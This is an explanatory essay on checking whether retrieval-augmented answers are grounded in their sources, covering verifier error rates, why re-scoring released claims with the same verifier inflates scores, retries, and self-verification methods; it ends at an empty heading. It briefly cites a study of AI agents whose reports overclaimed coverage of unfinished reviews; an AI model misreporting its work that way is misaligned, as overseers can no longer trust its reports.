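# Can a model verify the grounding of its own answers, and what does an evaluation learn by re-running the same verifier?

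## Grounded answers and the two uses of a verifier

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, has a large language model answer from documents instead of from memory alone. Google's AI Overviews work this way, and so do ChatGPT with web search and the chatbots that companies build on their own manuals and policies. Most of these systems provide links or footnotes so that readers can check the answer against the documents. Many developers also have a model do this check before the answer appears.

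The steps are much the same in every system. A user types a question, and a search component returns the best-matching passages from a collection such as the web or a firm's files. Software puts the question and the passages into one prompt, and the model drafts an answer with citations. The system then checks the draft. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a research system in which software splits the draft into statements, each with whatever citations the model attached (sometimes none), and a model checks whether the retrieved passages, alone or in combination, entail each statement. The system discards the statements that fail, and the rest can go into the answer that the user sees.

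Some systems search again at this point. They draft an answer, extract the checkable claims, look up evidence for each one, then revise the answer and add citations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such designs, reports that this roughly doubles the waiting time and identifies two weaknesses. The check cannot correct a claim if the collection lacks the evidence, and a model required to cite something may cite an unrelated passage.

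### Grounded claims and true claims

A claim is *grounded* if the source cited or retrieved for it supports it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test that people can apply. The person first checks that the sentence makes sense by itself, then puts "According to P" in front of it, where P is the source passage, and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone specifies who he was and when. In the paper's running example, the completed claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out.

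The test does not measure whether P is right. Rashkin and colleagues left that out on purpose because they wanted source quality measured separately. So a claim can be true or false whether or not it is grounded.

The Harrison claim is grounded and true. The source paragraph gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), so the reader only has to subtract to get his age at the release.

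A claim can be grounded and still be false. A BBC reporter published a page on his own website with an invented ranking of technology journalists at competitive hot-dog eating, placing himself first. Within a day, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it, as he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. An answer that cites his page and names him champion passes the "according to" test.

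Now suppose a system cites the Harrison paragraph for the claim that he was born in Liverpool. The claim is true but ungrounded, because the paragraph never mentions the city. This is common. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports that in an outside audit of AI Overviews by the company Oumi, 56% of the accurate answers cited sources that did not support them.

The last combination is ungrounded and false. The Decoder reports that when Google was asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the correct answer, the Little River.

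Sources can also contradict themselves. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes an AI Overview on the Bob Marley Museum. One of its links led to a Wikipedia page that gives the founding year as both 1986 and 1987. The Overview gave 1987, which was wrong. The page supports either year, so a verifier needs another rule for such cases.

Product documentation tends to blur the distinction between grounding and factual accuracy. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes grounding as whether a response is "factually accurate based on the source", and a hurried reader will miss the qualifier "based on the source".

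### From an answer to a score

A verifier takes a claim and a source and returns a verdict on whether the source supports the claim. To score a whole answer, software has to split the answer into claims, pair each claim with one or more passages, collect the verdicts and add them up. Each step involves a choice that affects the score.

Splitting the answer into claims is the least obvious one. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software for LLM applications, counts "Refunds take 5 business days and go to the original payment method" as two claims. The service in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats every sentence as one claim and requires the source to entail all of it. Its documentation gives the example of an answer whose first sentence is that James Cameron directed *Titanic* and whose second is that it starred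 Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. Winslet was in the film but Pitt wasn't, so the second sentence gets no citation and the answer scores 0.54, compared with 0.99 for a fully grounded one. If the service had split the second sentence into two claims, two of the answer's three claims would have passed.

The number of checks is the number of facts multiplied by the number of documents. According to *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. Tang, Laban and Durrett count a claim as supported if at least one document supports it by itself. A claim whose evidence is split between two documents therefore counts as unsupported, though they saw no need to combine documents in the datasets they studied.

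For the total, Langfuse uses the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. *Bidirectional RAG* (2025), which describes a system that can add its own answers to its document store, averages probabilities instead. With $S$ the sentences of the answer and $X$ the retrieved documents, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max_{x \in X} P(x \text{ entails } s)$$

and the system requires at least 0.65. An average like this can hide a bad sentence. If nine sentences score 0.95 and the tenth scores 0.05, the answer comes out at 0.86 and clears the bar with the bad sentence still in it.

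### Classifiers, judges and their errors

Two main kinds of verifier are in use. An *entailment classifier* is a model, usually small, trained for the single task of estimating whether a document entails a sentence. The best one in *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters and accepts a claim when its score exceeds 0.5. For part of the training data, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact of a claim follows only from two sentences read together. They then had it write the document again with one of the two sentences left out, so that the claim lost its support. They mixed about 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 older ones. The classifier matched GPT-4 on their benchmark at a four-hundredth of the cost. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a separate comparison on about 3,000 claims with human labels, in which MiniCheck did slightly worse than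 GPT-4o, which got 84% right. (GPT-4 also helped to decide which training examples counted as unsupported, so a small classifier can carry over some of a large model's mistakes.)

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose model with written instructions, which can be very short. *ThinknCheck* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the judge to decide whether the document entails the claim, using only the facts in the document, and to give a few lines of reasoning followed by YES or NO. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has the judge sort passages into those that support the claim, support part of it, refute it or are irrelevant, and treats the whole claim as refuted if any part is contradicted. Under that rule, both founding years of the Marley museum would presumably fail. Langfuse warns that judges by default mark true statements as supported, so they grade truth when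 the developer wanted grounding. It advises explicitly forbidding outside knowledge in the prompt.

Either kind of verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* is an ungrounded claim that the verifier accepts, and a *false flag* is a grounded claim that it rejects. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports recent rates for both on the current test set of the MiniCheck benchmark, which has 29,320 claims with human judgments of whether the document supports them. Such judgments are called *reference labels*, and researchers treat them as correct when counting a verifier's mistakes. Two commercial "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability and no text, rejected 11% and 12% of the grounded claims and accepted about a third of the ungrounded ones. On a sample of 2,992 claims, a general-purpose frontier model rejected about 20% of the grounded claims and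 accepted about 20% of the ungrounded ones.

On that sample, all three had balanced accuracies within two points of one another, so a single accuracy figure would have made them look interchangeable. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of grounded claims kept and the share of ungrounded claims caught. Hobbs and Hinson sell a rival checker and tested each model with one prompt of their own, so another user might get better figures. The rates are also averages over eleven datasets, and one of the decision models caught 84% of the ungrounded claims in one dataset but 37% (21 out of 57) in a set of news summaries.

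False flags matter more than their low rate suggests because most claims are grounded. The largest dataset in the benchmark has 15,102 grounded claims and 1,269 ungrounded ones. On it, the same decision model kept 93% of the grounded claims and caught 79% of the ungrounded ones, which means about 1,000 correct flags, 1,100 false flags and 270 missed ungrounded claims. A developer who sees that more than half of the flags are false will be tempted to lower the threshold, which would let more ungrounded claims through.

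### Blocking and scoring

Developers put verifiers to two uses. One is the *production check*, in which the verifier runs inside the working system before the user sees anything, and the system blocks, removes or rewrites what fails. Google Cloud promises a verdict in under half a second so that a chatbot can check every answer. AWS lets a developer set a minimum score, such as 0.7, and its service replaces any response that scores lower with a prepared message. *Released claims* are the claims that get through the production check.

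When used for *evaluation*, the verifier produces a score for the system, usually after the answer has gone out. Langfuse suggests that scoring 5 to 10% of live traffic is typically enough to see a trend. The same verifier can serve both uses, and in the AWS service one setting switches between them. BLOCK stops a low-scoring response, while NONE lets it through and only reports the detection.

A verifier's mistakes have different effects in the two uses. In a production check, a false pass shows the reader an ungrounded sentence, and a false flag deletes a grounded one. In an evaluation, false passes raise the score and false flags lower it. The score therefore mixes the system's errors with the verifier's, unless the evaluator has measured both error rates against reference labels and corrects for them.

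A large evaluation from May 2026 illustrates both the use and the difficulty of verification. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. The 130 questions came from two public benchmarks. A parser that used no model extracted each sentence with its citations, and software fetched the cited pages. The evaluation then tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on the topic of the claim, and whether the page supported the specific facts. An LLM judge decided the second and third tests, and in the third it counted facts that the page contradicted, omitted or left uncertain as failures.

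For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and between 81% and 96% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. Onweller and colleagues call this last figure factual accuracy, but it measures grounding, because the judge compared each claim only with the cited page. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, lowered the figure from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the paper gives no confidence intervals for the steps in between.

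The judge's errors may account for part of these scores. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they report no false-pass or false-flag rate. A judge that wrongly rejects a fifth of grounded claims, as the frontier model did in Hobbs and Hinson's sample, would give a flawless system about 80%. Wrong rejections may therefore explain much of why the top score is only 77%, but a rate of one in five is not enough to explain the lowest score, 39%. The parser may also have lowered the scores, since it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

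The choice of source matters at least as much. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 198 questions about cryptocurrency and looked for support anywhere in the material that the model's tools had returned. Only 1% to 6% of claims had no support. In the stricter test, only the page that the model had cited counted as support. GPT-5.2 appears in both studies, with 1.6% of its claims unsupported in *CryptoAnalystBench* and 41% in the stricter test, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ.

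In both of these studies, outsiders scored finished answers. A developer with one good verifier may want to use it both to check answers before release and to evaluate them afterward. If the verifier is the same model that wrote the answers, it may well repeat errors such as misreading the Goldsboro page. LLM judges have also tended to score their own model's outputs too high, a bias called self-preference. Whichever model does the checking, every released claim has already passed the verifier once, so a second run on the same sources at the same threshold will mostly repeat the earlier verdicts, including the false passes.

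## What a second run of the same verifier measures

An invented example shows how much such a score can hide. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 claims, of which 900 are grounded and 100 are not. Verifier A passes 95% of the grounded claims and 20% of the ungrounded ones, so the system releases 855 + 20 = 875 claims, of which 97.7% are grounded. Verifier B also passes 95% of the grounded claims, but it passes 70% of the ungrounded ones, so the system releases 855 + 70 = 925 claims, of which 92.4% are grounded. A reader would find an ungrounded claim about once in every 44 released claims with A and once in every 13 with B.

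Suppose the developer now evaluates each system by running its verifier again on the released claims. If the verifiers are deterministic, they always return the same verdict for the same claim and source, as a classifier with a fixed threshold more or less does. Every released claim then passes again, and both systems score 100%. A system would also score 100% if its verifier accepted every claim, or if it used a rule unrelated to grounding, such as accepting only claims with an even number of letters.

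The essay *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives a joking example from search engines. If researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, BM25 gets a perfect score even if its results are bad.

### When verdicts vary between runs

LLM judges can return different verdicts on the same input, so some answers that wrongly passed by luck fail on a second run. The score still doesn't measure grounding.

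Let $p_i$ be the probability that the verifier passes claim $i$ on any one run. Assume that the two runs are independent, so that the service isn't just returning a stored answer. The expected number of released claims is the sum of the $p_i$ over all the drafts. A claim passes both runs with probability $p_i^2$, so the expected number that the system releases and the re-run also passes is the sum of the $p_i^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

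$$\text{re-run score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

where $E$ is the average over all the drafts, including the rejected ones. (Strictly, this is a ratio of two expected counts and not the expected value of the ratio, but with 1,000 claims the difference is negligible.)

The grounded share of the released claims has a very similar formula. Let $g_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ is grounded and 0 if it isn't. Then

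$$\text{grounded share} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The re-run differs from the grounded share only in using $p_i$, the verifier's own tendency to accept claim $i$, in place of $g_i$, the correct answer for that claim.

In the simplest random case, the two runs are independent. Every grounded claim passes a run with probability 0.95, and every ungrounded claim passes with probability 0.20 under A or 0.70 under B. Under A, 875 claims are expected to pass the first run and 900 × 0.9025 + 100 × 0.04 = 816.25 to pass both, so the score is 816.25 / 875 = 93.3%. Under B, 925 are expected to pass the first run and 900 × 0.9025 + 100 × 0.49 = 861.25 to pass both, so the score is 861.25 / 925 = 93.1%. The scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points, although the share of claims passed by the first run that are grounded differs by 5.3 points.

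The table also includes two extreme cases, a verifier that catches every ungrounded claim and one that catches none. All four verifiers pass 95% of the grounded claims.

| Ungrounded claims passed | Claims released | Grounded share | Re-run score, fixed verdicts | Re-run score, random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 855 | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| 20% (A) | 875 | 97.7% | 100% | 93.3% |
| 70% (B) | 925 | 92.4% | 100% | 93.1% |
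| 100% | 955 | 89.5% | 100% | 95.5% |

The verifier that catches nothing gets the highest score in the last column. The reason is that the re-run takes off points only when a verdict changes. The formula can also be written as

$$1 - \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[p]}$$

and $p(1-p)$ is the probability that a claim passes the first time and fails the second. A verifier that always accepts ungrounded claims never changes its verdict on them, so they push the score up. Most of the points that A and B lose come from grounded claims. The re-run rejects about 59 of A's released claims, and 43 of those are grounded.

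### How much verdicts vary in practice

Real claims of the same kind don't all have the same chance of passing. A verifier will accept or reject the easy ones every time, but its verdict on a few others will change between runs. Several groups have measured this by running a judge repeatedly on the same input, though mostly on tasks other than grounding.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare pairs of chatbot answers ten times over. The models ran at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always takes its likeliest next word and so ought to repeat itself. They still flipped between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For the main judge in the study, the changes were concentrated in a minority of the comparisons, and on those it flipped about 40% of the time. (Ayyagari suspects the way cloud servers batch and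 route requests, but did not test this.)

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a task closer to grounding. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review unfinished. It decided whether the agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage. Over eight runs on identical input, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

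Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, got less stable results from running two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 questions. About 30% of the questions got the same verdict every time, but for 28%, more than a fifth of the runs differed from the majority verdict. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and used the default temperature, so most grounding checks should be steadier.

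So a more realistic version of A would have $p_i$ at or near 0 or 1 for most claims. Suppose that of the 900 grounded claims, 840 always pass, 30 always fail and 30 pass half the time, and that of the 100 ungrounded claims, 15 always pass, 75 always fail and 10 pass half the time. The average pass rates are still 95% and 20%, and the released claims are still 97.7% grounded, but the re-run score rises from 93.3% to 98.9%. If B has the same split of grounded claims, and 65 of its ungrounded claims always pass, 25 always fail and 10 pass half the time, it also scores 98.9%, although its released claims are still only 92.4% grounded.

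A developer could therefore raise the score just by making the verifier less random. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) switched off random sampling in three open-weight models, so that each always gave the same output for the same input. A re-run of any of them would then match the first run 100% of the time. But on a benchmark of machine-written summaries, which people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles, balanced accuracy fell slightly for all three models, for example from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama 3.1, though drops that small could be noise.

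Repeatability might be a rough guide to a verifier's quality if steadier verifiers are usually more accurate. The three models that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested fit that pattern. Over three runs, the models' agreement with themselves was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their balanced accuracies were 59%, 70% and 79%, respectively.

Other comparisons show that a more repeatable judge can be less accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B gave a response the same score each time in 97.3% of cases, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, yet Llama's scores tracked human ratings less closely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges and tested 16 of them for repeatability. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest preference for answers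 in one position and the third-lowest agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively right answers. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

The weak but steady judges in these two studies are mostly small models, and some frontier judges in Norman and colleagues' cohort were both steady and accurate. But a developer can't tell from a high re-run score whether the system's verifier is accurate.

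### Retries

The system described so far drops claims that fail verification. Many systems instead have the model rewrite a rejected claim, which can make the released answers worse without changing the result of a deterministic re-run.

Suppose the system allows three attempts at each claim, the original and two redrafts. An ungrounded claim stays ungrounded, perhaps because the search never found the evidence, and each new wording gets a new verdict with the same chance of passing. A rejects an ungrounded claim all three times with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so its false-pass rate rises from 20% to 48.8% over the three attempts. Nearly all the grounded claims also pass, so the system releases about 900 grounded claims and 49 ungrounded ones, and the grounded share falls from 97.7% to 94.9%. With B, 97 of the 100 ungrounded claims pass, and the grounded share is 90.2%, barely above the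 90% in the original drafts. With unlimited attempts, every claim would eventually pass A too, so its check would not raise the grounded share at all.

A deterministic re-run still gives both systems 100%, because the wording the user sees is the wording that passed. A re-run with random verdicts gives A 91.1% and B 92.6%, which ranks them in the wrong order.

Retries don't do this damage when every attempt is a fresh draw, as likely to be right as the one before. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses this case. Let $a$ be the probability that an attempt is right and accepted, $b$ the probability that it is wrong and accepted, and $s = a + b$. The probability that attempt $j$ is the first accepted and is wrong is $(1-s)^{j-1}b$. Summing over all $j$ gives $b/s$, the probability that a released claim is wrong. For A that is 0.02/0.875, or 2.3%, the same ungrounded share as without retries,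 though the system now makes 1.14 attempts per claim on average.

So the effect depends on whether a redraft has a real chance of fixing the problem. If the model misread a passage that does contain the answer, a redraft might well be close to a fresh draw. If the passages don't contain the answer, the redraft won't be close to a fresh draw unless the system searches again or lets the model drop the claim.

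In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed the standard tests of a coding benchmark, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. Each program was a new attempt, but the problem remained just as hard, and wrong programs were more likely to pass on problems that needed many attempts. Weaker models had more false passes than stronger ones. When the researchers subtracted points for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. They note that they would have seen none of this if they had scored the programs with the same standard tests they used to accept them. The models are old now, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones as long as the tests miss some bugs.

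### What a re-run is good for

The most obvious use of a second run is to measure repeatability. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with stored responses turned off, and Ayyagari recommends at least five. Repeated runs give a margin of error for scores that depend on a judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran its judge ten times on 200 examples per task, including for faithfulness, which is much the same as grounding. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. This is narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

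A test that re-runs the same verifier should include the claims that the production check rejected. When two runs disagree about a claim, the claim is as likely to have failed first and passed second as the reverse. A re-run on only the released claims can find only disagreements in which the claim passed first, so it misses the other half.

Repeated runs can also improve the production check if its errors are random. A system could require each claim to pass twice before release. With independent verdicts, A would then release 812 grounded claims and 4 ungrounded ones, raising the grounded share to 99.5% but withholding 43 more grounded claims. In the realistic version of A, where 960 of the 1,000 verdicts never change, the same rule raises the share only from 97.7% to 98.0%. A majority vote instead makes the verifier's usual verdict more likely, whether that verdict is right or wrong. In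 the simple random case, a vote over three runs cuts A's false-pass rate from 20% to 10.4% but raises B's from 70% to 78.4%. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that majority votes added between one and three points of balanced accuracy for their three models, so on that benchmark the usual verdict was right more often than not.

A re-run can also expose a broken configuration. If a deterministic verifier passes only 80% of the claims it supposedly passed before, something is wrong with the setup. For example, the threshold may be different, a document may be missing, or the prompt may cut off the end of the source. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the software couldn't read about 24% of the verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model wrote them as free text in varying formats. Ayyagari then made the models return verdicts in a fixed format.

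Norman and colleagues warn that models on a company's servers can also change, sometimes without notice. A developer can watch for this by running the verifier every week on a fixed set of claims and sources. This set also needs claims that the verifier has rejected. If an update makes the verifier more lenient, the claims that used to pass will still pass, and the change will show only in the claims it used to reject.

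The re-run is also informative when the answer changes after the production check. A later step may shorten or translate the answer, or merge two sentences and lose a condition. The verifier has not checked the altered claims before, so its verdicts on them add information. If shortening turned 50 grounded claims into ungrounded ones, A would flag about 40 of them and B about 15. Both counts would be too low, but the developer could still see from the drop in the score that the later step is doing harm.

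Finally, the developer can run the verifier on all 1,000 drafts before any filtering. A passes 87.5% of them and B passes 92.5%, while the true figure is 90%. The verifier's verdicts did not determine which claims were scored, so the result depends on the drafts. If a better prompt raises the number of grounded drafts from 900 to 950, A's figure rises by 3.75 points and B's by 1.25. A developer can use this to compare versions of a system, and can correct the figures if the verifier's error rates are known. The comparison is no longer reliable if someone keeps adjusting the prompt until the verifier accepts more drafts, because its verdicts then influence the claims it scores.

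### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers have called this fault *incorporation bias* for decades. They measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test by comparing its results with a *reference standard*, which is whatever they use to decide who is ill. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022), a draft chapter of the Cochrane handbook on diagnostic accuracy, says this bias arises when the result of the test under study is part of the evidence for deciding that a patient has the disease. The test then agrees with the reference standard partly because the standard includes the test's own result.

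*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a hand X-ray used to predict whether a broken finger will need surgery. If researchers check the predictions against whether the patient had surgery, the X-ray will seem more accurate than it is, because surgeons look at it when they decide whether to operate. The paper reviews three studies of police officers' evaluations of drivers who may be on drugs. In all three, the field sobriety test was both a test under study and the standard for whether the person was impaired, which is very close to scoring a system with its own verifier.

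The bias can also distort comparisons between tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the standard for deciding which babies were infected included a marker that procalcitonin was being compared with, such as C-reactive protein. Reitsma and colleagues warn that this overstates the accuracy of whichever test is in the standard. They recommend a checklist for comparative studies that includes checking whether the reference standard incorporated any of the tests.

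The equivalent for grounded answers would be a benchmark that uses B to score several systems. The system that already uses B as its production check scores 100%, though only 92.4% of its claims are grounded. Suppose a competitor uses a different check, and 99% of the claims it releases are grounded. If B's pass rates are the same on these claims as on others, it passes 95% of the grounded ones and 70% of the rest, so the better system scores about 95%.

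In the medical cases, the test is usually one piece of evidence among several, so the bias is partial, while in a re-run the verifier is the entire reference standard. A re-run also differs in covering only released claims, so in the example, the 45 grounded claims that the verifier wrongly rejected don't count against the system. Reitsma and colleagues discuss a similar problem, *partial verification*, in which some patients never get the reference standard.

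A separate reference standard removes the incorporation but may leave other errors. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for infections at the roots of teeth, distinguishes a standard's independence from its accuracy. A specialist who reads a three-dimensional scan without having seen the ordinary X-ray provides an independent reading, but such scans still miss about a tenth of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

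According to Reitsma and colleagues, errors in the reference standard can make a test look worse than it is if they are unrelated to the test's own errors, and better if the test shares them. An evaluator who replaces verifier A with another model will still overstate the grounding of the released claims if both models misread the same passages.

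## Asking a model to check its own answer

The easiest verifier to set up is the model that wrote the answer, since the developer already has it running and needs only one more prompt. The simplest method is to ask for the check in the same conversation, where the model's input still contains the draft and everything before it. The developer can also open a new conversation and supply only a claim and a passage, or train the model to give a verdict after each sentence as it writes. In every case, the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce both the answer and the check, so a mistake that comes from the weights can recur in the check.

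### In the same conversation

In early tests of the simplest arrangement, models became less accurate after reviewing their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, or 13 more wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

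Earlier papers had reported gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a review could never change an answer that was already right. GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5% when the correct answers were used this way. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without them, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

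The drop in accuracy varied a lot between models. GPT-4 Turbo started at 91.5% and finished at 90% or 91%, depending on the wording of the review request. It lost one to three questions out of 200, which could be chance. Llama 2 started at 62% and lost at least 18 points with every wording. These models are about three years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### What the passage changes

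The mathematics tests gave the model nothing to check its answer against, so it more or less had to solve the problem again. In a grounding check, the model is given a passage and only has to decide whether it supports a short claim. For example, to confirm from memory that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, a model needs to have learned his birth date and the album's release date, but if the passage gives both, it only needs to subtract. So the 2023 result doesn't apply directly to grounding checks, and a model that can't reliably correct its own reasoning might still judge fairly well whether a passage supports a sentence.

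One objection is that the passage isn't new evidence, because the model already had it when it wrote the draft. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that a check adds justification to a claim only if it brings in new observations or an externally validated rule of inference, such as a mathematical derivation. The paper argues that one model's opinion of another model's output is neither, and that a more capable model wouldn't change that. By this standard, re-reading the same passage adds no justification.

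The argument is not based on experiments, and it concerns what justifies a claim rather than how often claims are wrong. A self-check can lower the error rate without new evidence if the model makes fewer mistakes answering a narrow question than writing a whole answer, as a well-known 2023 experiment found.

### In a fresh context: Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) used one model, the 65-billion-parameter Llama, for four steps. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft using the answers. In the paper's illustration, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model then asks itself where Clinton was born, answers Chicago, and removes her from the final list.

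The variants differ mainly in the third step. In the *joint* variant, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. In the *two-step* variant, it answers the questions in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. The *factored* variant gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. *Factor+revise* adds a separate step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks any inconsistency.

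For the two list tasks, the table gives the share of listed names that were correct. For biographies, it gives the share of facts that passed a separate fact-checking model with access to retrieved documents.

| Variant | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
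| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Removing the draft from the prompt helped on all three tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain that models tend to repeat errors already in their input. Asking narrower questions also helped. Only about 17% of the names in the Wikidata drafts were right, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names.

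Much of the improvement came from deleting facts, which shortened the average biography from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts in a draft, and 8.8 supported and 3.5 unsupported after factor+revise. The method therefore removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones. It worked less well on lists, where the two-step variant cut the number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68 but also cut the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38, because a self-check, like any other verifier, flags some correct answers as wrong.

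The wording of the questions also mattered a little. On the category lists, open questions gave 22% and yes/no questions 19%. In the paper's examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. The usual grounding prompt ("does this passage support this claim?") is a yes/no question. A developer could instead ask what the passage says about the topic and compare the reply with the claim, though a difference of three percentage points on 55 test questions is weak evidence for this approach.

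In Chain-of-Verification, the model answered every question from memory, so the method doesn't check grounding. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested adding retrieval to the third step but didn't test it. Later systems borrowed the separation of steps. For example, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) credits this line of work for its own separate stages of verification and repair.

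### Verdicts learned in training: Self-RAG

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) added special symbols to Llama 2's vocabulary so that the model could produce verdicts as part of its text. Three of the symbols indicate whether the passage fully supports a sentence, partly supports it, or doesn't support it.

The model learned to give these verdicts indirectly from GPT-4, which first labelled about 11,000 examples for support. Asai and colleagues trained a smaller critic model on those labels until it matched GPT-4 about 93% of the time. The critic then inserted verdicts into roughly 150,000 training texts. The final model learned to write both the text and the verdicts, so the system no longer needed the critic.

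When the finished model answers a question, it first decides whether to retrieve anything. If it does, it writes a candidate for the next sentence from each passage and follows each candidate with its verdicts. The score for support is

$$s_{\text{support}} = P(\text{full}) + 0.5\,P(\text{partial})$$

where the probabilities of the three verdicts add up to 1. The software adds this score to the likelihood of the sentence itself, along with similar scores for the passage's relevance and the answer's usefulness (the last at half weight), and keeps the best candidates. It can also discard unsupported candidates outright. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote that a man had been chief executive since 2010, while the passage said that he had stepped down in 2015, and the model marked its own sentence as contradictory.

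On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, 66.9% of the smaller model's citations and 70.3% of the larger one's passed the benchmark's own citation metric. ChatGPT with retrieval reached 65.1%. Models of the smaller size that had retrieval but no training on verdicts scored between 3% and 6%. These figures avoid the fault described in the previous section because they don't rely on the verdicts that selected the sentences. About three in ten citations still failed after the model had checked itself. Giving the support score more weight raised the share of good citations but made the text less fluent.

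There is much less direct evidence on the accuracy of the verdicts. Asai and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-4's support labels and agreed with 18. For the finished model, annotators mostly agreed with the verdicts in samples of 50 answers, but the paper gives no false-pass rate. The annotators also rated whether answers were plausible and supported, but they left out those the model had already marked as irrelevant or unsupported, so this rating can't show how often the model flagged answers wrongly.

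Researchers still run the smaller model for comparison, as *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) does, but it is built on Llama 2, which is long out of date. The design is still of interest because the check shares its context with the writing, while its standard for what counts as support came from a different model. The model gives each verdict straight after the sentence it judges, with the same text in the input, so the check shares as much context with the writing as it can.

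### Where a self-check can still fail

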